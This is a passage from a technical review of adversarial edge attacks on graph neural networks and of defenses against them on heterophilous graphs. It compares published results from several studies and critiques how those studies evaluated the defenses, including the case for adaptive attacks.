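| | FB100, clean | FB100, attacked | Snap Patents, clean | Snap Patents, attacked |
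|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.11 | 0.00 | 30.56 | 2.22 |
| GNNGuard | 67.22 | 0.56 | 28.33 | 9.44 |
| Pro-GNN | 51.11 | 33.89 | 27.22 | 17.78 |
| GCN-SVD | 50.56 | 41.67 | 27.78 | 25.00 |
| Features-only | 57.78 | 57.78 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| Chance, balanced classes | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

No defense matched the features-only model on either graph after the attack. On FB100, all three scored below chance. On Snap Patents, only GCN-SVD stayed above chance, by 5 points, a modest margin for 180 targets.

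On FB100, GNNGuard was the best of these models on the clean targets but almost the worst on the attacked ones. On Cora, under the same kind of attack, it still classified 58.33% correctly. One likely reason is that the FB100 features describe education and accommodation. If each user has about six such attributes, two users who share one of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.17, well above the 0.1 threshold below which GNNGuard's code drops an edge. An attacker could easily have found students of the same year or in the same building whom the GCN classifies as the other gender. The published results don't include how many edges GNNGuard removed, so this explanation is a guess.

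Pro-GNN again ran without its smoothness term, so its results don't show how that term would have coped with unlike neighbours.

### Why the low-rank defenses lost less

GCN-SVD lost only 9 points on FB100 and 3 on Snap Patents, mainly because it had little to lose. On the clean FB100 graph it was already at chance. Zhu and colleagues also tested how its accuracy depends on the number of components it keeps. These are the results on FB100, in percent, for the version that adds self-loops after truncation:

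| Components kept | Nettack targets, clean | Nettack targets, attacked | Whole test set, clean | Whole test set, after Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51.67 | 41.67 | 52.95 | 53.14 |
| 10 | 52.78 | 35.56 | 54.47 | 55.68 |
| 15 | 57.78 | 23.89 | 57.67 | 58.06 |
| 50 | 65.56 | 16.67 | 63.41 | 62.07 |

Every added component made the classifier more accurate on clean targets and more vulnerable to Nettack. With few components, the low-rank approximation loses most of the information about a particular user's links, including the links the attacker added. The attack is also weak relative to the whole graph, since adding 78 edges at one node produces a star with a singular value of $\sqrt{78}\approx 8.8$, whereas the largest singular value of FB100 is at least 77.5, its average degree. Neither fact depends on whether neighbours share labels or features, so unlike neighbours don't disable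 a low-rank defense the way they disable a filter. But this protection against Nettack comes from ignoring the target's own neighbourhood, and a model that doesn't use edges does that better.

The 41.67% in the comparison of defenses is also a favourable figure, from a version that adds self-loops before truncation and keeps 5 components. With 50 components, the same version was more accurate on the clean targets (55.00%) but scored only 23.33% after the attack. Nettack changes few edges outside its targets' neighbourhoods, so a defender who tuned the number of components on ordinary validation nodes would probably have chosen 50.

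Against Metattack, which spreads its changes over the whole graph, the ranking of defenses reverses. At a 20% budget on FB100, keeping 50 components gave 62.07%, compared with 56.56% for the features-only model, 60.89% for GNNGuard and 53.40% for Pro-GNN. So a defense that failed on nearly every Nettack target can be one of the better choices against a global attack on the same graph. For a graph like FB100, a ranking of defenses is useful only after the reader has decided which attack is the main concern.

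In FB100, a random friend's gender is almost no help in guessing a user's own. Yet GNNGuard reached 65.66% on the clean test set, 9 points above the features-only model, and truncation to 50 components also did well, so some of the friendships must be informative. For instance, friends who share accommodation may be more likely to share a gender, and GNNGuard gives more weight to friends with similar features. The homophily ratio $h$ is an average over all edges and can hide such a subset, so it is worth computing $h$ separately for edges with high and low feature similarity before concluding that a graph is useless.

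On the clean Snap Patents test set, the GCN scored 26.68%, only slightly above the features-only model's 26.25%. After Metattack, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and GCN-SVD all scored between 23.8% and 25.3%. Because the clean graph added so little accuracy, Snap Patents is useful for measuring how much attacked edges reduce accuracy, but not how well a defense preserves useful edges.

### A perfect score on Chameleon

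*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes Chameleon and Squirrel among its test graphs, in the original versions with duplicate nodes. The choice of attack matters especially on these graphs. With a budget of one edge, Nettack as an evasion attack fooled an undefended GCN on 1.87% of the targets on Squirrel and 3.07% on Chameleon. FGA, which follows the gradient of the loss, fooled it on 62.40% of the targets on both graphs. Even a simple baseline that changes random edges, favouring those to well-connected nodes, fooled it on 24.93% on Squirrel and 21.87% on Chameleon. Withstanding Nettack on these graphs is therefore very little evidence that a defense works, since the undefended model withstands it too.

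The paper gives contradictory accounts of its defense results. The main text describes RUNG, a defense that reduces the influence of edges with large feature differences, as the best on heterophilous graphs. The appendix lists RUNG among the methods that become unstable on these graphs, citing a fall from 18.63% to 1.47%, and describes GARNET's rise from 19.47% to 24.02% as an improvement. A note in the appendix tables that higher values are better adds to the confusion.

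The numbers themselves settle the matter. The main text gives the share of targets that each of seven attacks caused RUNG to misclassify on Squirrel. These seven evasion rates average 1.66%, which matches the 1.65% in the appendix, and the averages for Chameleon and for poisoning match as well. The percentages are therefore success rates of the attacks. Higher is better for the attacker and worse for the defense, so the main text is right about RUNG, and GARNET's rise means that it misclassified more targets. Read this way, these are the average shares misclassified with a budget of one edge:

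| | Squirrel, evasion | Squirrel, poisoning | Chameleon, evasion | Chameleon, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.9% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 43.8% |
| GARNET | 13.0% | 21.9% | 13.7% | 26.1% |
| GNNGuard | 31.4% | 31.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RUNG | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.3% | 12.3% |

GNNGuard's two results for Squirrel match to two decimal places, as do their standard deviations. Retraining on an altered graph should change at least a few predictions, so one result may have been copied by mistake. GCN-Jaccard is missing from the comparison on both graphs because of an implementation error.

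On Chameleon, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions, at any budget from one edge to five, because, according to the paper, GNNGuard had pruned every edge in the graph. Without edges, each prediction depends only on the node's own features, and the filter deletes any edge an attacker adds. Poisoning fails for the same reason. If the filter removes every edge both before and after the attack, training starts from the same data both times and, with a fixed random seed, produces the same model.

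GNNGuard had in effect become a features-only classifier. Any such classifier, however inaccurate, would have a misclassification rate of 0.00% on this test, because the benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already classifies correctly. This also undermines the paper's broader finding that defenses work better on heterophilous graphs. That finding is based on lower average misclassification rates, but the average includes GNNGuard's zeros, and other defenses may owe part of their low rates to the same effect. RUNG could be one of them, since it also weakens edges between nodes with different features.

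Two more measurements would distinguish these cases: the share of edges that still carry weight after the defense has run, and the clean accuracy compared with that of a features-only model. After Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates from Chameleon, their features-only model classified 36.7% of the nodes correctly. An evaluation could therefore find no successful attacks on a defense that removes every edge, even though the defense mislabels almost two thirds of the nodes.

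## Defenses that assume less about neighbours

GNNGuard withstood every attack on Chameleon by discarding the whole graph. A less drastic approach keeps the edges but limits how much they can dilute a node's own features. Other defenses pass information between similar nodes, but find them by comparing nodes that aren't direct neighbours. All of these defenses still assume something about the clean graph, and most also rely on the features.

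### Processing a node's own features separately

A GCN treats each node as one of its own neighbours. With $d$ neighbours and plain averaging, the node's own features get a weight of $1/(d+1)$, so every edge an attacker adds also dilutes them. Zhu and colleagues recommend models that keep the two sources apart. In layer $k$, node $v$ gets the vector

$$r_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{ENC}\left(\mathrm{AGGR}_1\big(r_v^{(k-1)},\dots,r_v^{(0)}\big),\ \mathrm{AGGR}_2\big(\{r_u^{(k-1)}:u\in N(v)\}\big)\right).$$

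$\mathrm{AGGR}_1$ uses only the node's own earlier vectors, $\mathrm{AGGR}_2$ uses only its neighbours', and the learned function ENC combines the results. The vector $r_v^{(0)}$ depends only on the node's features, so changing edges cannot alter it. GraphSAGE places the node's vector next to the average of its neighbours' vectors and multiplies the pair by a weight matrix, which gives each half its own weights. APPNP first predicts each node's class from its features and then repeatedly mixes that prediction with its neighbours' predictions. H2GCN and GPRGNN also handle a node's own information separately from its neighbours'.

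Theorem 3 of Zhu and colleagues covers a simple version, a single layer that mixes the two sources in a fixed proportion $\alpha$:

$$f(A,X;\alpha)=\big((1-\alpha)\bar A+\alpha I\big)XW,$$

where $\bar A$ averages over the neighbours without a self-loop. The setting is the same as for their theorems on homophily. If the attacker joins the target to a node of another class that has $d_a$ neighbours, the target's margin falls by

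$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(C-1)}{d_a\big(C(h+\alpha(1-h))-1\big)}.$$

When $h$ is above the chance level $1/C$, a larger $\alpha$ shrinks the numerator and increases the denominator. The theorem concludes that for $\alpha>1/(1+d_a)$, a harmful edge change does strictly less damage than in a layer with an ordinary self-loop. (With plain averaging, the self-loop's weight depends on the target's own degree, so the threshold should be $1/(1+d)$. The proof mentions both.)

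For example, suppose a node has four neighbours, three of them from its own class. Features that point to the correct class count as 1, and the others as −1. Averaging with a self-loop gives $(1+3-1)/5=0.6$. After an attacker adds four neighbours from the other class, the average is $(1+3-5)/9=-0.11$, and the prediction changes. With $\alpha=0.5$, the score only falls from 0.75 to 0.375. Adding more edges can't make it negative, because the neighbours' average can't go below −1.

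Giving more weight to a node's own features reduces accuracy when those features are misleading. If this node's features counted as −1, averaging with a self-loop would still classify it correctly before the attack, with a score of 0.2, because its neighbours' features outweigh its own. With $\alpha=0.5$, the score would be −0.25 and the node would be misclassified. Theorem 3 doesn't capture this drawback because it assumes that every node's features point to its own class. Under that assumption, a classifier that ignored the graph would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

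The design therefore drops the assumption that neighbours resemble the node and relies more on the node's own features being informative and genuine. It helps little on a graph without features, such as Polblogs, or against an attacker who can edit the features.

Below chance-level homophily, the result can reverse. In the trading network described earlier, where buyers deal only with sellers, $\alpha=0.5$ would give every trader the same mixture of buyer and seller features, so raising $\alpha$ from the self-loop's 0.2 towards 0.5 would make the classifier more fragile. According to the proof, this happens when the partner has more than $(C-1)/(1-hC)$ neighbours, which is about 12 on Snap Patents. GraphSAGE can avoid the problem because its separate weights let it learn that having seller neighbours is a sign of being a buyer.

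### Adding low-rank approximation

Zhu and colleagues also combined the design with truncation to a few singular values. These are the accuracies in percent on the nodes Nettack targeted, in the same poisoning test as before:

| | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 18.33 | 20.56 | 0.00 | 2.22 |
| GPRGNN | 21.67 | 24.44 | 2.78 | 4.44 |
| GraphSAGE | 36.67 | 31.67 | 33.89 | 16.67 |
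| APPNP | 58.33 | 56.11 | 36.67 | 25.00 |
| GCN-SVD | 53.33 | 28.89 | 41.67 | 25.00 |
| H2GCN-SVD | 70.00 | 65.00 | 59.44 | 28.89 |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 71.67 | 67.78 | 60.00 | 26.67 |
| Features-only | 64.44 | 70.56 | 57.78 | 30.00 |

The design alone is not always enough. GPRGNN uses it but did hardly better than the GCN, possibly because training gave too little weight to the node's own features. The design helped on every graph when combined with truncation. GraphSAGE-SVD beat GCN-SVD by 18 points on FB100 and by 39 on Citeseer.

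The combination looks weaker against the features-only classifier. On FB100, GraphSAGE-SVD led by 2.2 points, or four of the 180 targets. It also scored exactly 60.00% on the clean targets, so it probably used the graph very little even without an attack. The features-only model won on Citeseer and Snap Patents, and tied with H2GCN-SVD on Pubmed at 86.11%. The combination won by a clear margin only on Cora.

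Under Metattack on Cora with a 20% budget, GraphSAGE-SVD scored 68.86% and GCN-SVD scored 47.82%. The gap shrinks to 3–9 points if GCN-SVD adds its self-loops after truncation, a crude way to protect a node's own features.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the most robust model on every graph under Metattack was one that processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours'. On FB100 they name CPGNN, which also learns how strongly each pair of classes tends to link and scored 61.58%. But a version of GCN-SVD they tested, with 50 components and late self-loops, did slightly better. When they applied Metattack after training, most models lost less than 2 points, and the defended models had no clear advantage.

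### Certified robustness

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, not just specific attacks such as Nettack and Metattack. The defender makes many copies of the graph, randomly adds and deletes edges in each, classifies the node on every copy and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, with high probability no attacker who adds at most $r_a$ edges and deletes at most $r_d$ can change the outcome.

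Zhu and colleagues deleted each edge with 40% probability and added each missing edge with 0.1% probability. On Cora, this leaves an average paper with about 2.5 of its original links and adds about 2.5 random ones. For correctly classified nodes, the table gives the average number of added edges the guarantee covers. It also gives the accuracy of the majority vote on the clean graph.

| | Cora | FB100 | Snap Patents |
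|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.06 (74.4%) | 1.14 (54.2%) | 0.06 (26.2%) |
| GraphSAGE | 0.13 (79.6%) | 1.50 (56.7%) | 0.19 (26.8%) |
| H2GCN | 0.46 (79.3%) | 1.76 (57.4%) | 0.59 (27.0%) |
| APPNP | 1.86 (72.0%) | 1.92 (57.9%) | 1.68 (27.5%) |

Models with separate processing did better on all three graphs, but even APPNP's guarantee covers fewer than two added edges on average. A features-only classifier ignores edges, so its guarantee against edge changes is unlimited and needs no smoothing. APPNP is only about one point more accurate than that classifier on FB100 and Snap Patents, but about 7 points more accurate on Cora, where giving up the unlimited guarantee is more reasonable. Zhu and colleagues did not certify GraphSAGE-SVD or H2GCN-SVD, because each random graph would need its own decomposition.

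### Comparing nodes by their neighbourhoods

The defense that Zhu and Ai propose, NSPGNN, assumes that nodes with similar neighbourhoods belong together, whether or not they are neighbours themselves. It replaces the graph in four steps:

1. Compute $AX$, whose rows add up the features of each node's neighbours, and $A^2X$, which adds up features over all two-step paths.
2. For each of these two matrices, compute the cosine similarity between the rows of every pair of nodes.
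3. Link each node to the $k_1$ nodes most similar to it (the positive graph) and, in a separate graph, to the $k_2$ least similar ones (the negative graph). This gives two graphs of each kind.
4. Train a GNN whose layers compute

$$H^{(l)}=\sigma\left(H^{(l-1)}W_s+\hat A_pH^{(l-1)}W_o+(I-\hat A_n)H^{(l-1)}W_d\right),$$

where $\hat A_p$ blends the two positive graphs, $\hat A_n$ blends the two negative ones, and the model learns the blend for each node. The first term processes the node's own features separately. The second makes nodes more like those with similar neighbourhoods, and the third makes them less like those with the most different ones.

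The observed edges now only describe neighbourhoods, and features no longer pass along them. In the trading network, filtering edges by neighbourhood similarity would keep the harmful ones, as the previous section showed. But building new edges from the same comparison links buyers to buyers, since they all have sellers as neighbours.

The replacement assumption fails when different classes have the same kind of neighbours. If customers and suppliers both deal only with shops, NSPGNN will tend to link customers to suppliers. NSPGNN also performs poorly on nodes with few neighbours, because if a node has only one, adding a single false edge makes half of its neighbourhood false.

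Zhu and Ai tested NSPGNN against Metattack and MinMax, both global attacks. The table compares NSPGNN's percentage accuracy with that of the best of seven other models, including GARNET. Metattack ran out of memory on Crocodile, another Wikipedia network.

| Graph | Model | Clean | Metattack, 25% | MinMax, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | NSPGNN | 73.84 | 60.53 | 53.05 |
| | Best other | 71.01 | 54.84 | 47.79 |
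| Squirrel | NSPGNN | 62.21 | 49.98 | 41.53 |
| | Best other | 53.68 | 37.45 | 33.19 |
| Crocodile | NSPGNN | 71.96 | – | 59.36 |
| | Best other | 69.82 | – | 60.76 |

These results probably overstate how well NSPGNN works. A clean accuracy of 74% on Chameleon suggests that the tests used the original version of the graph, which contains duplicate nodes. The positive graph links those duplicates to each other, much as GARNET's nearest-neighbour step can. NSPGNN's lead is largest on Squirrel, where it is already 8.5 points before any attack. On Crocodile the lead is small, and GARNET did better at the largest MinMax budget.

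Zhu and Ai also report that NSPGNN beat GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN on Cora, Citeseer and Photo. These results are better evidence for comparing neighbourhoods, but only on homophilous graphs. The positive graphs contribute most of NSPGNN's benefit. Leaving out the negative ones lowered its score by 0.1 points on Chameleon and 1.4 on Squirrel under the 25% Metattack.

### Filters that skip direct neighbours

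EvenNet (2022) and Mid-GCN (2023) keep the observed graph and change how features spread through it. Both are easiest to describe as filters, using the definitions in Gong and colleagues' survey. Let $P=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ be the normalised adjacency matrix. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $I-P$ lie between 0 and 2, and each is the frequency of a pattern over the nodes. Low-frequency patterns change little between neighbours, while high-frequency ones tend to change sign. A filter multiplies each pattern by a factor $g(\lambda)$.

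EvenNet uses only even powers of $P$:

$$\sum_k w_kP^{2k},\qquad g(\lambda)=\sum_k w_k(1-\lambda)^{2k},$$

with learned weights $w_k$. A node receives its own features and those of nodes at the end of paths of two, four or more steps, but nothing along a single edge. The factor is the same for $\lambda$ and $2-\lambda$, so the filter treats agreement and alternation between neighbours equally. EvenNet can therefore drop the assumption that neighbours are alike and assume instead that a neighbour's neighbour is.

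With two classes, that assumption holds surprisingly often. A buyer's neighbour is a seller, and the seller's neighbours are buyers. More generally, suppose every node has a share $h$ of neighbours from its own class. A two-step path returns to the starting class if both steps stay in the class or both steps switch, which has probability

$$h^2+(1-h)^2.$$

The probability that a two-step path ends in the starting class is 0.82 at both $h=0.9$ and $h=0.1$. Near $h=0.5$, the method has no useful signal. On FB100, the probability would be 0.502.

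With more classes, two switches no longer have to lead back. If a node's other neighbours are spread evenly over the remaining $C-1$ classes, the probability becomes

$$h^2+\frac{(1-h)^2}{C-1}.$$

With five classes and $h=0$, the share of two-step paths that end in the starting node's class is 25%, compared with 20% by chance. With the values for Snap Patents, it is 20.5%. An uneven pattern of links between classes can be misleading. If each shop deals with eight customers and two suppliers, then 80% of a supplier's two-step paths end at a customer. The same is true of a customer's two-step paths, so the two classes can't be distinguished by paths of even length, only by the nodes' own features.

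Two-step paths also have a drawback on homophilous graphs. For Cora, with an $h$ of 0.804 and seven classes, the formula gives a 65% chance that a two-step path connects nodes of the same class, compared with 80% for a direct edge.

Skipping direct neighbours weakens some attacks more than others. Suppose an attacker joins a target node with four neighbours to a partner from another class. With plain averaging, the partner makes up a fifth of the target's one-step average. In the two-step average, that fifth goes to the partner's neighbours, which now include the target. If the partner has one other neighbour, half of that fifth returns to the target and the other neighbour makes up 10% of the average. If it has 20 others, they make up 19%. EvenNet should therefore weaken attacks that use poorly connected partners, which Nettack mostly chose on FB100 and Snap Patents, but not attacks that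 use well-connected ones.

Mid-GCN suppresses both ends of the frequency range, on the theory that attacks disturb the middle least. The simplest filter with this shape is the product of a low-pass and a high-pass filter:

$$(I+P)(I-P)=I-P^2,\qquad g(\lambda)=\lambda(2-\lambda).$$

This filter subtracts from each node's features a weighted sum of the features of nodes two steps away. It multiplies the middle frequency by 1 and the frequencies at both ends of the range by 0, which is a problem when the class pattern lies at either end. The pattern has frequency 0 if classes never link to each other, and frequency 2 in the trading network. In both cases the filter would erase it, along with the class information in the nodes' own features. In the two-class model above, a fraction $1-(2h-1)^2$ of the class pattern survives, which is 64% at both $h=0.8$ and $h=0.2$.

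Mid-GCN thus replaces the assumption that neighbours are alike with the assumption that nodes differ from their surroundings in ways that reveal their class. This assumption suits clean graphs with very strong homophily poorly, although a model can reduce the resulting loss in performance by shifting the band of frequencies it keeps. The published tests of EvenNet and Mid-GCN include Metattack, but they are less informative about an attacker who chooses which nodes to connect based on where their two-step paths lead.

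### Inferring a new graph or adding to the old one

LHS (latent homophilic structures) responds to heterophily by inferring a new graph in which linked nodes are alike. It doesn't assume that observed neighbours share a label, but it does assume that nodes' features and connections are enough to identify which nodes are alike. Where both are ambiguous, the inferred links will be wrong.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, use LHS as a baseline for a method that adds to the graph instead of cleaning it. The method has four steps:

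1. An autoencoder compresses each node's features and neighbourhood into a vector, while a learned mask hides edges that look unreliable.
2. A diffusion model learns to generate new vectors for a given class.
3. The autoencoder turns these into synthetic labelled nodes with edges to existing nodes.
4. Any GNN trains on the attacked graph together with the synthetic nodes.

All the adversarial edges stay in the graph. On Citeseer, adding 785 synthetic edges only reduces their proportion from 25% to about 20.6%, by Wang and colleagues' measure.

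RGDM also applies its low-rank assumption differently from GCN-SVD or Pro-GNN. With the compressed vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$, the training loss includes the penalty

$$\sum_{i>r_0}\lambda_i(ZZ^\top),$$

the sum of all eigenvalues after the first $r_0$. Cross-validation sets $r_0$ between 10% and 90% of the highest possible rank. The adjacency matrix can therefore have full rank, as long as the leading directions of $Z$ contain most of the information about the labels. Wang and colleagues warn that on a heterophilous graph, the penalty could discard directions that matter for classification.

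They tested LHS alone and LHS trained on the enlarged graph, using Metattack on Chameleon and on Actor, a network of actors. The accuracies are in percent:

| | Chameleon, LHS | Chameleon, LHS with RGDM | Actor, LHS | Actor, LHS with RGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.31 | 74.02 | 38.87 | 41.80 |
| 15% budget | 71.87 | 72.98 | 36.79 | 39.01 |
| 25% budget | 70.03 | 72.41 | 35.37 | 37.90 |

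RGDM helped in every case, but more as extra training data than as protection. On Actor, it added 2.9 points on the clean graph and 2.5 under the largest attack. The high accuracy on Chameleon again suggests that the duplicates are still in the graph. These figures also do not isolate the effect of the low-rank penalty. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty from a GCN-based version on Cora, Citeseer, Polblogs and Pubmed, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.5 points at a 25% budget. Removing the loss term that favours a sparse, filtered neighbourhood lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 4.7 points.

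Augmentation can't make up for a weak classifier. On Cora at a 25% budget, RGDM raised the GCN's accuracy from 47.5% to 61.4%, slightly below the 62.1% that Jin and colleagues measured for a features-only model. With SG-GSR, a recent robust GNN, RGDM raised accuracy from 77.8% to 79.1%, so most of the 79.1% comes from SG-GSR.

### Learning which classes normally link

An unusual edge between two classes may be noise, or it may be exactly the kind of link the graph is about. Zhang and Kuruoglu (2026), in *Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Graphs with Heterophily*, try to separate the two in heterogeneous graphs. These have several types of nodes or edges, such as authors, papers and institutions, and may or may not be heterophilous. Their model, HGUL, has three parts:

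- A nearest-neighbour graph links nodes with similar features, within the pairs of node types that are allowed to link.
- A filter starts from the feature similarity of each observed edge, learns a weight for it during training and drops edges below a threshold.
- A class-affinity matrix summarises how strongly each pair of classes is connected:

$$\hat C=Y^\top(I-\alpha P)^{-1}Y,\qquad \alpha=0.85.$$

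Each row of $Y$ gives a node's class, and the inverse adds up paths of every length, with less weight on longer ones. The heterogeneous version also learns a weight for each pair of node types. HGUL assumes that classes link in a stable pattern that it can learn, rather than that neighbours share a label.

The affinity matrix captures that pattern only roughly because it mixes odd and even paths. In the trading network, the buyer-buyer affinity would be 3.6 per buyer and the buyer-seller affinity 3.1, although no two buyers are linked. Computing the matrix also requires labels for all nodes, so HGUL fills in the missing ones with predictions from a GNN trained on the observed graph. If someone has poisoned that graph, the predictions may be wrong. They can be poor even on clean data, since a standard GNN of this type scored 46.9% on ogbn-mag and 23.1% on oag-cs, both academic networks.

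Zhang and Kuruoglu use the affinity matrix to produce extra features for each node, not to decide directly which edges to drop. The filter uses feature similarity and the classification loss. The formula for the extra features multiplies a class-by-class matrix by a node-by-feature matrix, but the two matrices' sizes don't match, so anyone implementing the method would need to check the code.

Their ablation gives a rough idea of what each part contributes. These are accuracies in percent, on the clean graphs and with 20% noise:

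| | ogbn-mag, clean | ogbn-mag, noise | mag-year, clean | mag-year, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGUL | 54.21 | 53.50 | 46.11 | 43.82 |
| Without nearest-neighbour graph | 54.11 | 52.72 | 45.88 | 43.77 |
| Without edge filter | 53.98 | 51.78 | 46.07 | 43.29 |
| Without class affinities | 52.66 | 51.97 | 44.29 | 43.82 |

As expected, the filter hardly matters on clean graphs and helps more on noisy ones. The affinities add about 1.5 points on ogbn-mag with or without noise. On mag-year, they add 1.8 points when the graph is clean but nothing when it is noisy, perhaps because noise corrupts the pattern they are meant to capture.

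The noise in these tests was random edge changes consistent with the node types. No attacker chose the edges to cause errors, so the results apply more to faulty data collection than to sabotage.

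## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows its assumption

Random noise is generated without regard to the defense, while an attacker who knows how the defense works can choose edges that the defense will keep. Most published tests fall between these cases because they use transfer attacks, which optimise the edges against an undefended GCN. Good results in such a test show that the defense stops the edges that work best against a GCN, but not that it stops those that would work best against the defense itself.

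### Why a pattern in one attack's edges is weak evidence

When attacking an undefended model, Nettack and Metattack tend to join dissimilar nodes, and neither attack penalises such edges. A defense based on this pattern will hold against an attacker who knows about it only if attacks that avoid dissimilar pairs can't do comparable damage.

The toy classifier from the beginning shows how easily an attacker can avoid a filter. One edge to a theory paper with counts (0, 5) moved the average for paper $t$ from (2, 1) to (1.5, 2). Suppose a defense deletes edges to papers that have no neural-network words. If the attacker picks a theory paper with counts (1, 5), the average becomes (1.75, 2), and the prediction still changes, although the wrong class wins by half the margin.

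The attacker also has many edges to choose from. If a filter blocked 60% of the roughly 3.1 million pairs of nodes in the usual version of Cora, about 1.2 million would remain, and an attacker with a 5% budget needs about 250. The filter helps only to the extent that the remaining pairs are less damaging. If they do half as much damage per edge, the defense has roughly doubled the budget the attacker needs, which may be worth having. An adaptive attack measures this increase, which a histogram of Nettack's edges can't show.

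### How Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven defenses

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses into categories and picked one from each, usually the most cited. The seven they picked were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN (which represents nodes as probability distributions), GRAND (which trains on randomly altered features) and Soft-Median-GDC (which replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median).

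They used Citeseer and a graph they call Cora ML. Cora ML has the same numbers of nodes, edges and features, and the same $h$, as the Cora graph in most of the studies above, so it is probably the same graph. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Targeted attacks could change up to twice as many edges as the target had neighbours. Each data split had 120 targets, spread evenly over six ranges of degree from 1 to 25.

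In the study, the attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defense. For each budget, the study kept whichever of several attacks did the most damage. For comparison, it also computed attacks on an ordinary GCN and transferred them to the defended models.

Many defenses did poorly with their published settings, so the researchers retuned them, which improved their robustness to the adaptive attacks while keeping clean accuracy constant. They tuned the baseline GCN in the same way, since an untuned baseline makes any defense look better.

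Every score from such a test is an upper limit on the defense's true robustness, since a better attack might exist. The limit is probably tighter for the GCN, because researchers have spent years developing attacks on it. The defenses could therefore be even less robust relative to the GCN than the results suggest.

### Relative area under the curve

Accuracy at a single budget depends on which budget the evaluator picks. Averaging over all budgets creates another problem, because accuracy keeps falling at budgets where any sensible defender would have stopped using the graph. For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore count only the accuracy above a features-only classifier. If $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy at budget $b$ under the strongest attack found, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the features-only accuracy, the relative area under the curve is

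$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which $c(b)$ falls to $a_{\text{MLP}}$. They rescale the result so that the features-only classifier scores 0% and a classifier that is always right scores 100%.

The Metattack results that Jin and colleagues published for Cora can serve as an example. Their features-only model scored 62.1%, and these are the points by which two other models exceeded it:

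| Budget | GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.4 | 20.9 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 20.2 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 16.9 |
| 15% | 3.0 | 14.3 |
| 20% | below the floor | 11.2 |
| 25% | below the floor | 7.6 |

If the points are joined with straight lines, the GCN reaches the floor at a budget of about 17.7%. A perfect classifier never reaches the floor, so the rescaling needs an end point, which is set to 25% here. With that end point, the GCN scores 19% and Pro-GNN scores 41%.

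A defense that gives up clean accuracy for robustness scores lower on this measure, because its curve starts lower. Defenses that discard the graph also score low. For example, GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon would become a relative area of about zero.

The measure generously assumes that the defender switches to the features-only classifier at exactly the right moment. With a poisoned graph, validation accuracy can show when to switch, but an evasion attack may go unnoticed until the errors turn up. Accuracy at a few fixed budgets is also worth reporting.

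For targeted attacks, the study uses the ordinary area under the curve. Attacks with the largest budgets succeed against nearly every target, so the area mostly reflects how quickly attacks reach that point as the budget grows.

### What the adaptive attacks found

Adaptive attacks lowered these areas by 40% on average compared with transfer attacks, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative drop in area rather than 40 points of accuracy, so a defense with Pro-GNN's 41% in the example above would fall to about 24%.

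Under the strongest global attacks, almost half of the defenses performed worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others performed about the same as it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported. The ranking also depended on the graph. GRAND, for instance, was a good choice on Citeseer but less so on Cora ML.

GCN-SVD fared worst. On Cora ML, a global attack that changed 2% of the edges (about 100) reduced its accuracy to below 24%. Mujkanovic and colleagues also report accuracies of 24% and 9% in two of their four main test settings. Random guessing among seven classes would be right about 14% of the time.

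Entezari and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack on GCN-SVD, and it did much less damage, even though it could change entries throughout the matrix by fractional amounts instead of adding or removing whole edges. Including an adaptive attack in a paper therefore isn't enough to show that a defense is robust. Against Pro-GNN, changes computed after training at first worked as poisoning only if the defender retrained with the same random seed. A tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that Pro-GNN was robust, but a later version of the attack removed most of this dependence on the seed.

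The study also reports that models with higher clean accuracy had higher relative areas, and concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to edge attacks. Part of this correlation comes from the measure, since the curve starts at clean accuracy.

Both graphs are small homophilous citation networks. The researchers ran one test of a cosine-similarity filter on ogbn-arxiv, which has about 169,000 papers. The filter helped somewhat against a transfer attack but did slightly worse than the GCN against an adaptive attack. That result comes from a single random seed.

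### The successful edges had different properties

Attacks on different defenses chose different kinds of edges, so effective attacks don't all leave the same traces. GCN-Jaccard's filter forced the attacker to join nodes with some features in common, but the added edges joined nodes of the same class just as often as in attacks on the GCN, and were therefore no less misleading. This makes sense for Cora, where papers on different subjects can easily share a word.

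Against GNNGuard, the attacks added edges between nodes with very similar features and relied more on deleting edges, which a filter can't restore. A larger share of the edges they changed were between nodes of the same class than in attacks on the GCN, which suggests GNNGuard did block some of the more harmful edges.

The attacks on GCN-SVD exploited well-connected nodes, and they changed the strong components of the adjacency matrix more, and the weak ones less, than attacks on the ordinary GCN did. Some effective attacks on the ordinary GCN also changed mainly the strong components. This is perhaps the most damaging result for the low-rank argument, because it shows that attacks don't always target the weak components, even when there is no low-rank defense to evade.

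No single altered graph is likely to defeat every defense, but some came close to working as general tests. When the researchers applied the edges found for each model to all the others, the attack made for the model itself did the most damage in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the edges made for Pro-GNN often worked well against other models too. They published the altered graphs as a first check for new defenses. A defense that fails on any of them isn't robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. GCN-SVD, for example, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made for it.

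### Attacks that preserve homophily

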